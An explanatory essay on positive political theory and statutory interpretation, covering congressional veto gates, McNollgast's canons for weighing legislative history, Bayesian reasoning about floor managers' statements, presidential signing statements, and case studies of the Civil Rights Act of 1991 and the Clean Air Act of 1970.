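# Pivotal legislators and statutory intent in positive political theory

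## How a bill becomes law in Congress, and why its intent is disputed

Positive political theory is the study of political institutions through models of actors who pursue goals under rules. Scholars who apply it to lawmaking treat a statute as the outcome of choices by legislators and presidents who want different things and can act only through set procedures. "Positive" here means descriptive. Rodriguez (1994) points out in *The Positive Political Dimensions of Regulatory Reform* that such a theory cannot recommend a legal reform without a view about what the law ought to achieve. One of the theory's main uses has been in statutory interpretation, which is deciding what a law means when its words leave the matter open.

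The Civil Rights Act of 1991 left open whether it covered conduct before its enactment. Its only general provision on timing was that it "shall take effect upon enactment". In the mid-1980s Barbara Landgraf worked the night shift at a plastic-bag plant in Tyler, Texas, where a co-worker repeatedly harassed her. She sued in 1989 under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that forbids discrimination in employment. The trial court found that she had been harassed but not that the harassment had forced her out of her job, and Title VII at the time gave no damages in that situation. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, President George H. W. Bush signed the new Act, which allowed damages of the kind she wanted.

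The Act's supporters disagreed about whether it applied to pending cases. Senator John Danforth, the bill's Republican sponsor, stated in a Congressional Record memorandum for himself and six colleagues that the Act "shall not apply retroactively". Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat who also backed the bill, answered that the courts would have to determine how far it reached such cases. The day before, Danforth had advised judges to take such statements "with a large grain of salt". The Senate then passed the bill by 93 votes to 5, according to *Key Vote 102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 238* in Voteview's roll-call database.

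In 1990 both chambers had passed a similar bill with an explicit clause that applied its damages section to pending cases. Bush vetoed it, partly over its "unfair retroactivity rules", and the Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override him fell one vote short. The 1991 Act had no such clause. When Landgraf's case reached the Supreme Court, Justice Stevens (1994), in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, thought it likely that dropping the clause was one of the compromises that made the Act possible. He would not infer more than that, because Congress might have settled on some narrower retroactivity, such as covering pending cases but not finished ones. In his view the legislators had "agreed to disagree". He relied on an old presumption that a law does not apply retroactively unless Congress has made that intention clear, so Landgraf lost.

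A majority of the 1991 Congress may well have favoured retroactivity, as Stevens acknowledged, but a majority's wishes become law only through the process the Constitution sets out. Thirty-four senators and a president had stopped the 1990 bill.

### The stages of a bill, and who can stop it

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual route and warns that many bills skip stages or go through them in a different order.

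| Stage | Who can stop the bill | What it takes to get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee | The chair, by never taking the bill up | The full committee can act on the bill itself |
| Full committee | The chair, who chooses which bills get a hearing or a vote; a majority of the members | A majority vote to "report" the bill; a few bills reach the floor without one |
| House scheduling | Majority-party leaders; the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine seats of thirteen | A "special rule" setting the terms of debate, or a fast track called suspension of the rules |
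| House floor | A majority of those voting; under suspension, just over a third | A majority for the special rule and another for the bill; under suspension, two-thirds |
| Senate floor | Usually 41 senators, by refusing to end debate; one senator can cause long delay | Cloture, a vote to limit debate, which usually takes 60 of 100, then a simple majority |
| Agreement between the chambers | Either chamber; in a conference committee, a majority of either side's delegates | Both chambers must pass the same text |
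| President | The president, by veto | A signature, or in most cases ten days without action, Sundays excluded |
| Override | Just over a third of those voting in either chamber | Two-thirds in each chamber |

Senators can refuse to end debate on the motion to take up a bill and again on the bill itself. The conference committee, a temporary panel that negotiates a common text, produces a report that neither chamber can amend. Conference committees have become less common. Rybicki (2025), in *Considering Legislation on the House Floor*, notes that the chambers now more often send amendments back and forth until they agree. An actor with a veto can shape a law without using the veto. Successful veto overrides are rare, for example, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president while writing the bill.

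Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who sign their joint work "McNollgast", call each of these points a veto gate, meaning a stage at which a person or group can stop a bill or make it harder to pass. *Legislative Intent* (McNollgast 1994) counts as pivotal anyone who holds a veto gate, along with the swing voters whose support a bill needs. Few gate holders can block a bill outright. Colleagues can overrule a subcommittee chair, for example, but doing so takes time and favours. The harder the chair is to overrule, the more of the chair's wishes they will include in the bill to avoid a fight.

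### The record that Congress leaves behind

At most of these stages somebody produces a document. Lawyers call the whole collection legislative history, and its parts have different authors:

- *Hearings.* Witnesses from agencies, industries and interest groups give testimony, and committee members question them.
- *Markups.* Committee members offer amendments to the text and vote on them.
- *Committee reports.* Committee staff, working mainly for the chair, draft an explanation of the bill's provisions. The report also contains the votes taken in markup and an estimate of the bill's cost.
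- *Floor debate.* Any member can speak, or can insert a written statement into the Congressional Record, as Danforth did.
- *Conference documents.* The delegates of the two chambers explain the compromise they have reached.
- *Abandoned text.* This includes earlier versions and failed amendments. In 1991 the House bill began with explicit retroactivity, which the Senate's substitute left out; two proposals to rule retroactivity out expressly failed as well.
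- *Presidential messages*, such as Bush's veto message of 1990.

Some lawyers also count what agencies do with a law after it passes as evidence of its intent. McCubbins and Rodriguez, in *What is New in the New Statutory Interpretation?*, call this perhaps the most controversial evidence of all. Judges who use the legislative record trust some parts of it more than others. According to Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, some judges consider a committee report better evidence of what Congress understood than a floor speech by a member who did not sponsor the bill.

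The sources need to be ranked because politicians sometimes misrepresent what they want. Economists who study information distinguish cheap talk, which takes no effort and carries no penalty if false, from costly signals, which are informative because they take effort or expose the speaker to a penalty for lying. An outsider who doesn't understand a message can still infer from the effort behind it that the sender thought it worthwhile. A penalty reduces lying by making some lies unprofitable. McNollgast give a committee's vote to send a bill to the floor as an example of effort, since members could have spent the time on something else. Their example of a statement that carries a penalty if false is the committee majority's report.

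By this test the exchange between Danforth and Kennedy seems to be weak evidence, because each man had a reason to want to influence later judges and neither had anything obvious to lose. Danforth did give an argument. *Futch v. Stone* (1992), an early decision on the same question by the federal trial court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, quotes him explaining that he read the Supreme Court's cases as making new laws prospective unless Congress directed otherwise. Bush had more to lose by vetoing the 1990 bill, but the meaning of his veto was also unclear. The bill would also have reopened some finished cases, and *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* notes in a footnote that the Attorney General's memorandum behind the veto may have objected only to that, so a judge could accept the veto as sincere and still be unsure what it was about.

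Penalties require someone who can impose them, so the theory relies on the relation between principal and agent. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who has her own interests and knowledge. When the House lets a committee draft a bill, the House is the principal and the committee is its agent. The committee's members know the subject better than their colleagues do and may want a different law. Once the bill has passed, Congress is the principal of the agencies and courts that apply it. Many judges accept this description and, as Brannon reports, aim to act as Congress's "faithful agents".

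### What a majority wants

The simplest account of a law's meaning is that it means what the majority wanted, and sometimes one policy would win a majority vote against any alternative. Suppose five legislators must set a ceiling on the damages that a worker can win. Their ideal points, the policies each likes best, are $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000, and each prefers a ceiling closer to her ideal point over one farther away. The status quo, the policy that stays in force if no bill passes, is $0. A ceiling of $100,000 would win a vote against any other figure, because the three members with the highest ideal points prefer it to anything lower and the three with the lowest prefer it to anything higher.

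So the middle member's ideal point beats every alternative. The economist Duncan Black published this result, the median voter theorem, in 1948. It requires that the options lie along a single line, that members compare them two at a time, and that each member likes a policy less the farther it is from her ideal in either direction. Under these conditions, as McNollgast put it, every winning coalition must contain the median member.

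Procedure affects the outcome even in this simple case. If a committee that favours high damages could offer a bill that nobody may amend, it could propose a ceiling of $190,000 and win by three votes to two, because the median member prefers any ceiling below $200,000 to none. If passage required four votes, the committee would also need the member at $50,000, who would refuse any ceiling above $100,000.

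When the options can't be ordered along a single line, majority rule can fail to produce a winner. For example, three legislators might choose among a *strong* bill with high damages for future cases only, a *modest* bill with low damages that also covers pending cases, and no bill.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A, who wants high damages | strong | modest | no bill |
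| Legislator B, who cares about workers already in court and fears large awards | modest | no bill | strong |
| Legislator C, who dislikes new liability, above all for past conduct | no bill | strong | modest |

A and C prefer the strong bill to the modest one, A and B prefer the modest bill to no bill, and B and C prefer no bill to the strong one. For every outcome, two of the three legislators prefer another, so majority votes cycle among the three outcomes.

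The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can always yield a consistent group ranking if it accepts any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, compares two options using only the members' rankings of those two, and gives no single member the power to dictate the result. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that where policy has two or more dimensions and no option beats all the others, someone who controls the agenda can use a series of majority votes to move the group from any policy to any other, provided that members vote sincerely at each step.

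Congress does not keep moving from one outcome to another like this. Kenneth Shepsle and Weingast explained that the rules determine which proposals come to a vote and in what order, and that this is enough to produce a definite result, called a structure-induced equilibrium. Suppose the rules of the three-member body put the strong bill against the modest one, and then the winner against no bill. If everyone votes sincerely, the strong bill wins the first vote and loses the second, so nothing passes. But if A anticipates this and votes for the modest bill in the first round, it wins both votes and becomes law. If C chairs the committee, she can keep both bills from reaching a vote.

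The stability makes intent harder to work out. A voted against the bill she liked best, so her vote alone would mislead a judge about her preferences. The law also depends on the order of business, not just on what the members wanted. Shepsle later argued that Congress is a "they" and has no intent to find. McCubbins and the political scientist Arthur Lupia have disputed that conclusion.

### What judges do with it

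Judges disagree about how much of this is relevant to interpreting a statute. Textualists keep mainly to the enacted words, because only those words passed both chambers and went to the president. Purposivists prefer the reading that best advances the statute's purpose. Intentionalists, as McCubbins and Rodriguez define them, hold that the will of a law's authors should govern when its meaning is disputed. In his separate opinion in Landgraf, Justice Antonin Scalia took the textualist position that only the text, not legislative history, can clearly reflect general agreement. A purposivist could start from the Act's declared aim of adequate protection for victims of discrimination. An intentionalist would ask what the people who made the 1991 compromise thought they had agreed to.

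The current Supreme Court rarely relies openly on legislative history. A student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, *The Incompatibility of Textualist and Originalist Approaches to Legislative History*, reports that four justices declined to join one part of an otherwise unanimous opinion in *Delaware v. Pennsylvania*, apparently because that part relied on legislative history. In the recent case on presidential tariffs, which depended on a 1977 emergency-powers law, the justices argued about what Congress had likely intended. Yet according to Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site, neither the opinion of three conservative justices nor the concurrence of three liberals discussed the law's legislative history.

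Legislative history has not disappeared, though. In *Legislative history lives on*, an essay of April 2026, the law professor Abbe Gluck finds textualist justices citing older decisions that had themselves relied on it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett quoted words from a 2004 opinion that came straight from a Senate report, but she did not mention the report. Gregory Katsas, a textualist appeals judge, told a panel that he had done much the same on purpose, to avoid the fuss a direct citation would cause. These examples are better evidence of where a justice's account of a statute came from than of whether the legislative history changed the result. Demand for legislative history may still grow. In 2024 the Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Because judges must now interpret such laws themselves, SCOTUSblog expects lawyers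 to show them more committee documents and floor debates.

A judge who consults the record of the 1991 Act will find statements by Danforth, Kennedy, and a president who had vetoed one version and signed another. Dozens of senators voted yes without explaining why. It is therefore disputed whose views, if anyone's, show what an unclear law means.

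## McNollgast: reading a statute as a bargain among those who could block it

McNollgast (McCubbins and his two co-authors) argue that an unclear law means what its pivotal supporters agreed to. *Positive Canons* (1992) sets out how to identify the enacting coalition, the group of legislators, usually with the president, whose joint agreement made a bill law. Canons are rules for reading statutes, and these are "positive" because McNollgast derive them from how legislators behave rather than from a view about which policies are good. *Legislative Intent* (1994) adds a way to decide which of the coalition's words and actions a judge can believe.

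A judge needs McNollgast's methods only when easier ones fail. She reads the text first, and if it is unclear, she looks at the structure and purpose of the whole statute and at related laws. If she still has no answer, she turns to the legislative history, which may support several readings.

### A statute as an incomplete contract

Economists call a contract incomplete when its terms don't cover some situation that later arises. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. A builder and a landowner might agree on a price and a finishing date but not on what happens if the city closes the only road to the site, because working through every possibility would take more time and money than it was worth. If the road closes and they end up in court, the judge can ask what the two would have agreed to if planning for it had taken no time or money. McNollgast want judges to fill the gaps in statutes the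 same way.

Legislators and their staff also have limited time to settle their differences, draft the text, decide whether to tell agencies and courts how to read it, and build a record that explains it. How much they leave unsaid depends partly on what they expect from judges. If they trust judges to follow the spirit of a deal, they can pass a law with unfinished details, which is useful when the facts are still uncertain. Otherwise they have to spell out far more, and some bills become too risky to pass. McNollgast think it matters more that judges fill gaps faithfully in statutes than in contracts, because two businesses can renegotiate, but Congress would have to take a new bill through every veto gate, and the coalition that passed the old one rarely stays together.

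McNollgast also use the comparison with contracts to answer people who doubt that 535 legislators can share an intent. The parties to any contract want different things, but nobody concludes that the contract is meaningless. When two corporations disagree about a contract, courts look at what their chief negotiators said and ignore what a particular shareholder may have thought. A union's agreement with an employer keeps its meaning even if most members would have preferred an offer that never came to a vote. Likewise, McNollgast argue that voting cycles don't make the meaning of an enacted bill less definite, even though another bill might have beaten it.

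Antonin Scalia, while still an appeals judge, objected that most legislators do not read committee reports, so judges who rely on the details of those reports let committee staff write the law. McNollgast reply that a client who only skims a contract negotiated by her lawyer has still agreed to it. She can safely skim it because the lawyer has good reasons to serve her. The reply depends on how well the legislature controls its committees, which is why much of their argument is about penalties.

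McNollgast accept that a coalition may deliberately leave a question open so that an agency or a court takes the blame for the answer. In that case, they would have the judge use the record to find the range of outcomes the members were willing to risk. Justice Stevens thought something similar had happened with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, whose supporters had "agreed to disagree" about whether it applied to pending cases. A judge can use the method to find that the coalition left a question open, but she then needs some other principle to decide the case.

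McNollgast also offer a reason why judges who feel no loyalty to Congress should care about the bargain. A court relies on agencies to carry out its rulings and on Congress for its money and much of its jurisdiction. A judge who wants to move policy her own way therefore has to know what the other players will tolerate, and the original bargain is useful evidence of that. This seems right, but it gives her a stronger reason to find out what the bargain was than to enforce it.

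### Whose agreement the bill needed

McNollgast picture a bill's progress as a decision tree in which different pivotal legislators choose the branch at different forks. How much a pivotal legislator can shape the bill depends on her power over the agenda, how much she knows about the alternatives and about what other members want, and how far the members' goals differ.

The five legislators setting a ceiling on damages have ideal points of $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000. If anyone may offer amendments, they settle on $100,000. The member at $300,000 is an ardent supporter, a legislator who wants a stronger bill than the one that can pass. She will vote for the bill and may well make the most speeches about it. But a judge who used her speeches to interpret an unclear clause could arrive at a ceiling that three of the five members would have voted down.

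Information can change the result, just as agenda power can. If only the committee chair knows how large awards usually are, she may be able to persuade the middle member that a $150,000 ceiling would have much the same effect in practice as a $100,000 one. Two bills can therefore pass through the same committees with the same supporters and still reflect different people's wishes, so McNollgast reject any fixed formula for weighing members' views.

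The president also belongs to most enacting coalitions, and McNollgast complain that courts usually forget this when looking for legislative intent. Suppose a president whose ideal ceiling is $40,000 can veto the five legislators' bill. He prefers any ceiling below $80,000 to none, so if they can't override him, the ceiling can't go above about $80,000. But if four votes can override him, the four members who want some damages can pass a ceiling just under $100,000 without his consent. A judge should then ignore his views, as McNollgast recommend for bills passed over a veto or by margins so large that a veto would have failed.

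They also exclude from the coalition some legislators who voted for the bill on final passage. These are members who opposed it in key votes, signed a minority report against it in committee, or offered failed amendments to kill or gut it. Many politicians will vote for a popular bill once they have lost the fight over its contents. A pivotal member also no longer speaks for the coalition on a point if the chamber later changed her language on it.

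The 93 to 5 vote for the 1991 Act is therefore a poor guide to who shaped it. Thirty-four senators had upheld the veto of the 1990 bill, and since only five voted against the 1991 Act, most of those 34 or their successors must have voted for it. If they switched because of a compromise, a judge following McNollgast's approach would ask what they and the president got in exchange. She would learn less from the dozens of senators who had supported the stronger 1990 bill.

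### Why some statements are more reliable than others

McNollgast explain in *The Political Economy of Law* that a bill's ardent supporters have reasons to contradict themselves. They describe the bill as broader than it is to show voters at home that they have won a great deal, but they assure hesitant colleagues that it is modest so that it will pass. Opponents call the same bill a catastrophe when they talk to their own voters, then tell colleagues that it hardly changes anything, hoping that judges will later read it narrowly. McNollgast therefore expect a conflicting record even where the coalition did reach an agreement.

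McNollgast put the most trust in the floor manager, the member whom the majority appoints to steer a bill through debate and answer questions about it. A floor manager has reasons to lie, since a misleading answer might win votes now or influence a court later. But colleagues can punish a lie by removing the member from a leadership post or a committee chair, which McNollgast say happens occasionally. They can also stop trusting the member. This may matter more, because Congress passes many provisions each year and the same people manage bills repeatedly. A member who misleads colleagues about one bill will find it harder to get their votes for the next.

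McNollgast argue that honesty is self-enforcing only for a member who speaks for all the others. Members gain from being able to rely on that person, so they have a reason to punish lying in that role. They have no such reason to punish exaggeration in ordinary speeches, because nobody can check what a colleague truly prefers and each member wants to be free to exaggerate for the voters at home.

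The timing of an answer also matters. Suppose a senator unsure about a bill asks the manager whether it covers small firms, and the manager says it doesn't. If courts follow such answers, the senator can rely on this one when she votes. A different answer might have lost her vote, and perhaps the bill. Her question is informative too, since she used scarce time to ask it and so presumably cared about small firms. Members can't change their votes in response to a remark added to the record afterwards. One House member admitted in an inserted statement to typing the words in an office rather than speaking them.

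The table below combines the rules from McNollgast's two accounts of how to read legislative history.

| Evidence | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Floor manager's answers, above all to pivotal members | High | The manager speaks for the majority, which can punish a false answer |
| Exchanges in which ardent and pivotal supporters agree on a reading | High | Both sides of the bargain accept the same account of it |
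| Committee majority's report | High, especially if the committee includes pivotal supporters as well as ardent ones | Its authors risk their control over later bills |
| Conference report | High | The delegates answer to their chambers, and both chambers vote on the result |
| Rejected amendments and deleted text | High, but only as evidence of what the law does not mean | Members used time and votes to refuse them |
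| President's explanation of a bill he proposed | Some, if Congress enacted his wording and did not contradict him | Congress could have changed the wording or disputed the explanation |
| Minority reports and opponents' speeches | Almost none | Their authors were not part of the bargain |
| Inserted remarks and members' individual speeches | None | Colleagues have no means of holding the speaker to them |
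| President's signing statement | None | Congress can neither amend nor reject it |

Votes outrank all of these statements, so if a floor manager's answer conflicts with what the chamber voted to do, the judge should follow the vote. Opponents' speeches get almost no weight, rather than none, because McNollgast's later account makes one exception, for an opponent who is trying to dissuade pivotal members from voting yes. This may be because those members could ask the bill's managers whether the opponent's warning was true.

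Danforth and Kennedy both belonged to the 1991 coalition, but neither accepted the other's reading of the Act. If they had jointly stated before the vote whether the Act applied to pending cases, a judge would have had much better evidence.

### How far one answer should move a judge

McNollgast use an invented case to show how much a judge can learn. A clause could mean A, B, C or D, and only one is right. After studying the text and structure of the Act, the judge gives A a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. She then finds all four readings in the legislative record. One legislator inserted A after the vote, and another inserted C to explain why some constituents liked the bill. An opponent gave B as the reason for voting no. The floor manager gave D in answer to a question.

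The judge treats the statements for A, B and C as cheap talk and learns nothing from them. Past experience tells her that floor managers answer correctly 90% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

P(D is right, given the answer D) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The probability of A falls to 0.04 / 0.26, or about 0.15, and those of B and C fall to about 0.08 each. A judge who ignored the record and still chose A would be wrong about 85% of the time.

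The result depends on how reliable the manager is and on what he tends to say when he is wrong. In McNollgast's calculation, he has a 10% chance of answering D whenever D is false, whichever other reading is right. This fits a yes-or-no question ("Does the clause mean D?"), or a manager who wants the law to mean D and names it whenever he misleads. If the question was open and his false answers are spread evenly over the three wrong readings, he would wrongly name D only a third as often, and the probability of D would rise to 0.87.

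| Manager's reliability | D, if every false answer is D | A, if every false answer is D | D, if false answers are spread evenly | A, if false answers are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

In McNollgast's version, a manager who is right half the time teaches the judge nothing, because he is as likely to say D when it is false as when it is true. Since A started out twice as probable as D, D overtakes A only if the manager is more than twice as likely to say D when it is true as when it is false, which means he must be right more than two-thirds of the time. For D to be more likely right than wrong, he must be right more than 80% of the time. If false answers are instead spread evenly, D overtakes A once he is right more than 40% of the time.

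The 90% figure is only an illustration. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, point out that a large enough windfall can be worth more to a spokesperson than a good reputation. If so, managers are probably least reliable about the clauses with the most at stake, and I expect many of those clauses to end up in court.

McNollgast claim that consulting the record in this way never leads to a worse choice in terms of probability. That holds for a judge who knows roughly how reliable the manager is. But if she believes the manager is 90% reliable and the true figure is 60%, she will choose D even though A is still the more likely reading, with a probability of 0.36 against 0.27 for D.

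They also use the example against judges who refuse to apply a statute wherever its text is unclear, and so leave the old law in force. They argue that this is the one result the coalition certainly did not intend, because nobody works to pass a law that changes nothing. But a law can change a great deal and still leave the old rule in place on a particular question. The 1991 Act allowed new damages in future cases, whether or not it also allowed them for workers like Landgraf who were already in court.

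In a second version of the example, the House manager answers C and the Senate manager answers D to the same question. McNollgast put A at 0.011 and C and D at 0.492 each. Their figures follow if C and D each get a weight of 0.9, which counts the case where both managers are truthful once in favour of C and again in favour of D. Yet the example began with four readings of which only one could be right, and on that assumption the two managers can't both be right. If their errors are independent and the other assumptions stay the same, the weights are:

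- A: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004
- B: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002
- C: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018
- D: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018

Dividing each by their sum, 0.042, gives probabilities of about 0.10 for A, 0.05 for B, and 0.43 each for C and D. A is then nearly nine times as probable as McNollgast reported. Their practical conclusion still holds, since C and D are still much more probable than A and B, and neither has a probability above one half.

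McNollgast thought the most likely explanation was that both managers were truthful and the coalition had disagreed without noticing. To allow for this, the judge must add a fifth possibility, that the House meant C and the Senate meant D. Suppose she gave it a probability of 5% beforehand. If the chambers did disagree in this way, both managers would truthfully give these conflicting answers 81% of the time. The weight of this possibility is therefore 0.05 × 0.81, or about 0.041, against 0.95 × 0.042, or about 0.040, for all the others together. The judge should now think it about as likely as not that the chambers disagreed. At this point, McNollgast would let her turn to other principles, such as consistency with other laws or deference to the agency's choice.

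### The president's part, and signing statements

When Congress can't override a veto, McNollgast infer from the president's signature that he preferred the bill to no bill. They also infer that Congress dealt with any serious misgivings he had, either by changing the provision he disliked or by giving him something he wanted elsewhere in the bill. The signature alone doesn't show which of these Congress did. The president who wanted a $40,000 ceiling would have signed a bill at $20,000 as readily as one at $79,000. Evidence of what he obtained has to come from earlier stages, such as the amendments Congress accepted and the provisions it removed before the final vote.

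A president may issue a signing statement when he signs a bill, sometimes to explain how he reads it. By then, members of Congress can no longer respond by changing the text or withholding a vote, so McNollgast conclude that a judge can learn nothing from the statement about the bargain. "Nothing" may be too strong, because presidents have to deal with Congress again and might lose some trust by issuing a misleading statement. But Congress has no penalty for a president equivalent to removing a floor manager from a post.

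Presidents seldom used signing statements to interpret laws until the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's Attorney General arranged for a widely used legal publication to print them alongside the legislative history. Rodriguez, Stiglitz and Weingast (2016), in *Executive Opportunism, Presidential Signing Statements, and the Separation of Powers*, counted nearly 600 interpretive statements on laws passed between 1950 and 2011. Presidents attached them to about 3% of all laws but to 21% of important ones, identified from a news publisher's lists of key votes. The number fell sharply after 2006, when the practice became publicly controversial.

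Rodriguez and his co-authors also modelled what would happen if courts treated signing statements as binding. In their simplest model, a law can take either the president's version or Congress's, and each side values its own version at 1 and the other's at 0. The status quo is worth *q* to both, where *q* is between −1 and 1. Without signing statements, Congress passes its own version whenever *q* is negative, and the president signs because 0 is better than *q*. When *q* is positive, one side or the other always prefers the status quo, so nothing passes.

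If the president could turn any law into his own version by issuing a statement, Congress would foresee this but still legislate when *q* is negative, because it too prefers 0 to *q*. The same problems would lead to new laws, but the president would decide what those laws contain, and Congress could only accept or refuse. McNollgast call this a constitutional "role reversal".

Binding signing statements can also prevent laws from passing when an agency has to carry them out. Suppose the agency is equally likely to choose either side's version. A new law is then worth 0.5 to each side on average, and both will agree to replace any status quo worth less than that to them. If a signing statement raises the president's chance to 0.7, the law is worth only 0.3 to Congress, which will refuse to replace a status quo worth 0.4. The president also loses, since he would have preferred a law with even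 chances. He can't avoid this by promising not to issue a statement, because he gains by issuing one once the bill is on his desk. A court that ignores signing statements can therefore leave him better off.

The effect depends on whom the agency initially favours. If the chance of it favouring the president was only 0.2, a statement that raised it to 0.4 would make him willing to sign more bills, and more laws would pass. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the statements often worsen gridlock, and they argue that courts should give them no legal weight.

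Courts have no settled practice on using presidential signing statements as evidence of a statute's intent. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., referred to one by George H. W. Bush in a 2009 case about torture claims, while another, in the western states, suggested in 2011 that they have little value for this purpose. In a survey about how agencies read statutes, discussed on the law blog Notice & Comment, signing statements ranked below conference reports but above floor statements by anyone other than a bill's sponsor, whereas McNollgast would rank them last.

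In 1992 a federal trial court in Illinois relied on one of Bush's statements about the 1991 Act to hold that the Act applied only to future conduct. Under McNollgast's canons, the court would have looked to earlier evidence: Bush's veto of the 1990 bill, and the absence of that bill's retroactivity clause from the bill he signed. This evidence gives the court's result some support, though Bush might have given way on retroactivity in return for something else. The canon about rejected text is less helpful, because explicit wording for and against retroactivity failed in 1991. A judge who applied the canon strictly would have to exclude both readings, which would leave a narrower kind of retroactivity or Stevens's view that the coalition had not settled the question.

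## The McNollgast method applied to two environmental statutes

McNollgast applied their canons to two rulings from the early 1970s in which judges sided with environmental groups against a federal agency. They concluded that one judge had misread the bargain behind the statute and the other had read it correctly.

### Air that was already clean

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits on air pollution, and each state wrote a plan for meeting them. Where the air was already cleaner than the limits required, the EPA allowed states to let it get dirtier, as long as it stayed within the limits. The Sierra Club and three other groups sued. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), Judge John Pratt of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Act did not permit this deterioration.

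Both sides could cite the text. One of the Act's stated purposes was to "protect and enhance the quality of the Nation's air resources". But in later sections Congress told the EPA to set limits only as strict as needed to prevent harm, and clean air can get somewhat dirtier without harming anyone. Pratt gave priority to the purpose. McNollgast would have given it to the later sections, because the bill's ardent supporters had to compromise there to win votes. They treat the statement of purpose as the ardent supporters' own work. But Pratt pointed out that Congress had taken the phrase from an Act of 1967.

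McNollgast grade five pieces of evidence that Pratt used, following a list by the political scientist R. Shep Melnick.

| Pratt's evidence | McNollgast's grade | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal guidelines of 1969, under which "significant deterioration" conflicted with the aim to "protect and enhance" | Costly but irrelevant | They concerned the 1967 Act, which gave the federal government no power to set national air quality limits |
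| Testimony in 1970 by health department officials, who then ran air policy, that the proposed Act would not let air quality decline | Cheap talk | Nobody could hold the officials to it |
| The Senate committee's 1970 report, which called for plans to keep clean air clean "to the maximum extent practicable" | Costly, but Pratt misread it | The committee went on to allow deterioration where there was "no available alternative" |
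| An EPA text of 1971 saying that the national limits did not allow significant deterioration | Costly, but evidence against Pratt | The EPA later withdrew it |
| Remarks by committee members at hearings in 1972 | Cheap talk | The members took no vote and settled no common position |

The last grade seems right, since the members spoke more than a year after the Act passed. The others are more doubtful. McNollgast's own canons give some weight to a president's explanation of his proposals, and the officials who testified in 1970 belonged to President Nixon's administration, which had proposed much of the Act. According to Pratt, they were explaining the same "protect and enhance" wording that Congress later enacted, so their testimony should carry some weight.

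The Senate report is the most important item, because McNollgast rank committee reports highly. They quote more of it in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, which McCubbins, Noll and Weingast published under their own names in 1989. After making an exception for cases with no alternative, the committee listed alternatives such as better control technology and careful choice of sites, and concluded that "deterioration need not occur". McNollgast take this to mean that polluters had to use the best available technology and that air quality could otherwise decline. But a committee that expected an alternative to be available nearly everywhere may well have meant clean air to stay clean. The passage rules out an absolute ban on deterioration, but it supports Pratt more than McNollgast's grade suggests.

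The EPA may not have withdrawn the text. Pratt quoted it as one of the agency's current regulations and called it "irreconcilable" with the regulation that let states plan for dirtier air. If it was still in force, McNollgast can't infer anything from its supposed withdrawal. In any case, the EPA wrote both regulations after the Act passed, so neither is good evidence of what Congress agreed to.

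### Did members from clean-air regions set terms?

McNollgast's main charge is that Pratt overturned a deal with legislators from undeveloped regions. On their account, these legislators joined the coalition late and accepted strict emission standards for new factories, but refused any rule against "the slightest bit of degradation" because they wanted their regions to grow.

Under McNollgast's canons, it would be strong evidence if a member had demanded this in debate or withheld a vote until the bill changed, but they cite nothing of the kind in either *Legislative Intent* or the 1989 article. In the earlier article, McCubbins and colleagues infer members' preferences from the places they represented. Only four of the fifteen senators on the Public Works Committee, which wrote the Senate bill, came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest. Several of the others came from rural states with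 little industrial pollution, or from southern states that were attracting industry. From this, they conclude that the committee would have preferred economic development in clean-air areas to a strict rule against deterioration. They expect the House to have liked such a rule more, because it would discourage factories from leaving the older industrial districts that many House members represented.

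They also compare the two chambers' bills. The Senate's version contained more exemptions and waivers, which they take as a sign that senators wanted weaker regulation. They admit that this is controversial, since other scholars have often assumed the Senate wanted the tougher law. Time (1970) called the Senate bill "the most draconian" in the new history of environmental politics.

The final votes don't identify a pivotal group. The Congressional Record (1970) shows that the Senate passed its bill by 73 to 0, so 36 of them could have voted no without defeating it. The House vote was 374 to 1, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine. A lopsided final vote may hide an earlier compromise, as with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A smaller group of senators could also have threatened a filibuster, since ending debate then took two-thirds of those voting. But the possibility of a filibuster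 shows only that clean-air senators could have been pivotal.

There is also some evidence that clean-air states did not want what McNollgast suppose. In 1976 Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who had led the work on the 1970 Act, listed the states that had gone to court over Pratt's rule. Senator Frank Moss of Utah quoted the list in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act Amendments* (1976) to rebut it. Twenty states had supported the rule, and only Utah, Arizona and Virginia had opposed it. The 1989 article names eight less industrial or fast-growing states with senators on the Public Works Committee in 1970. Six of them (Maine, New Mexico, Kansas, Oregon, Florida and North Carolina) were among the twenty. Of the other two, Virginia had opposed the rule, and Muskie reported that Alaska had since expressed support for it.

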